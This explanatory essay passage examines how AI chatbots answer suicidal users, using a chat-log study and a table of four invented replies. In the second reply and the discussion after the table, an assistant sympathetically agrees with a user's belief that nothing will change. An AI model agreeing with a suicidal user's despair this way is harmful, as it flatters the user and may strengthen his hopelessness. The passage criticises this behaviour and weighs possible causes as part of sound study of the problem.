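In the chat logs, the chatbots acknowledged users' pain somewhat more often than they discouraged self-harm. The difference may not be real, because it is only about seven messages out of 69, and people who checked the labels for acknowledging pain agreed with only half of them. Either way, acknowledging pain isn't a mistake. Moore and colleagues cite research that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, and Linehan developed her methods of validation for suicidal clients.

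The logs contain no measure of whether a chatbot questioned the user's hopelessness. The closest category, "discouraging self-harm," includes giving reasons to live, but it also includes refusing to describe methods and urging the user to stay safe. The table applies the study's first two categories, and a third for questioning hopelessness, to four invented replies to a user who writes, "Nothing is ever going to change, and I want to die."

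| Reply | Acknowledges the pain? | Discourages self-harm? | Questions the hopelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds unbearable." | Yes | No | No |
| "After all you've tried, of course you've stopped hoping." | Yes | No | No, it agrees |
| "That sounds unbearable. Please call a crisis line now, and don't be alone tonight." | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same reply, and once the user is safe, "You said nothing ever changes. Has any day this month been a little easier?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

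The first two replies would get the same labels, although the second tells the user he is right to have given up hope. That reply resembles one that sympathetically agrees with a user who says "I'm useless," and someone already certain that his life won't improve would probably find it more convincing than the others.

The third reply is roughly what companies train their models to give. For someone in immediate danger, it is much better than a debate about the future, but he may still believe the next morning that nothing will change. Many participants in the chat-log study had repeated crises, which Moore and colleagues took as a sign that crisis line numbers may not be enough for everyone. They suggested that crisis responders could join the chat directly, though a company could do this only for the small share of conversations that its system flags.

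Several things may explain why models leave a user's hopelessness unchallenged. Companies can easily check whether a reply contains a helpline or a dangerous instruction, and train on the result, but judging whether a reply agrees with a user's despair is harder. Human raters may prefer warmer answers, as they might for replies to everyday self-criticism. Questioning a suicidal person's beliefs can also go wrong. A user asked "Is it really that bad?" may feel that the assistant doesn't believe him, and in the experiments on validation, people who heard similar replies stayed upset. No study has compared these explanations.

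Contradicting a user who believes that his life won't improve is not a good alternative to agreeing with him. He may be ill, in debt or grieving, and some of what he dreads may happen, so an assistant has no fact that disproves his belief. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user with delusions, by contrast, ChatGPT acknowledges his fear and then tells him plainly that no aircraft can steal his thoughts, which it can do because the belief is impossible. Telling a hopeless user that "things will get better" is reassurance, which people with low opinions of themselves tend to doubt. An assistant could instead ask him, as a cognitive therapist would, which of his problems he thinks can never change and why he is sure.
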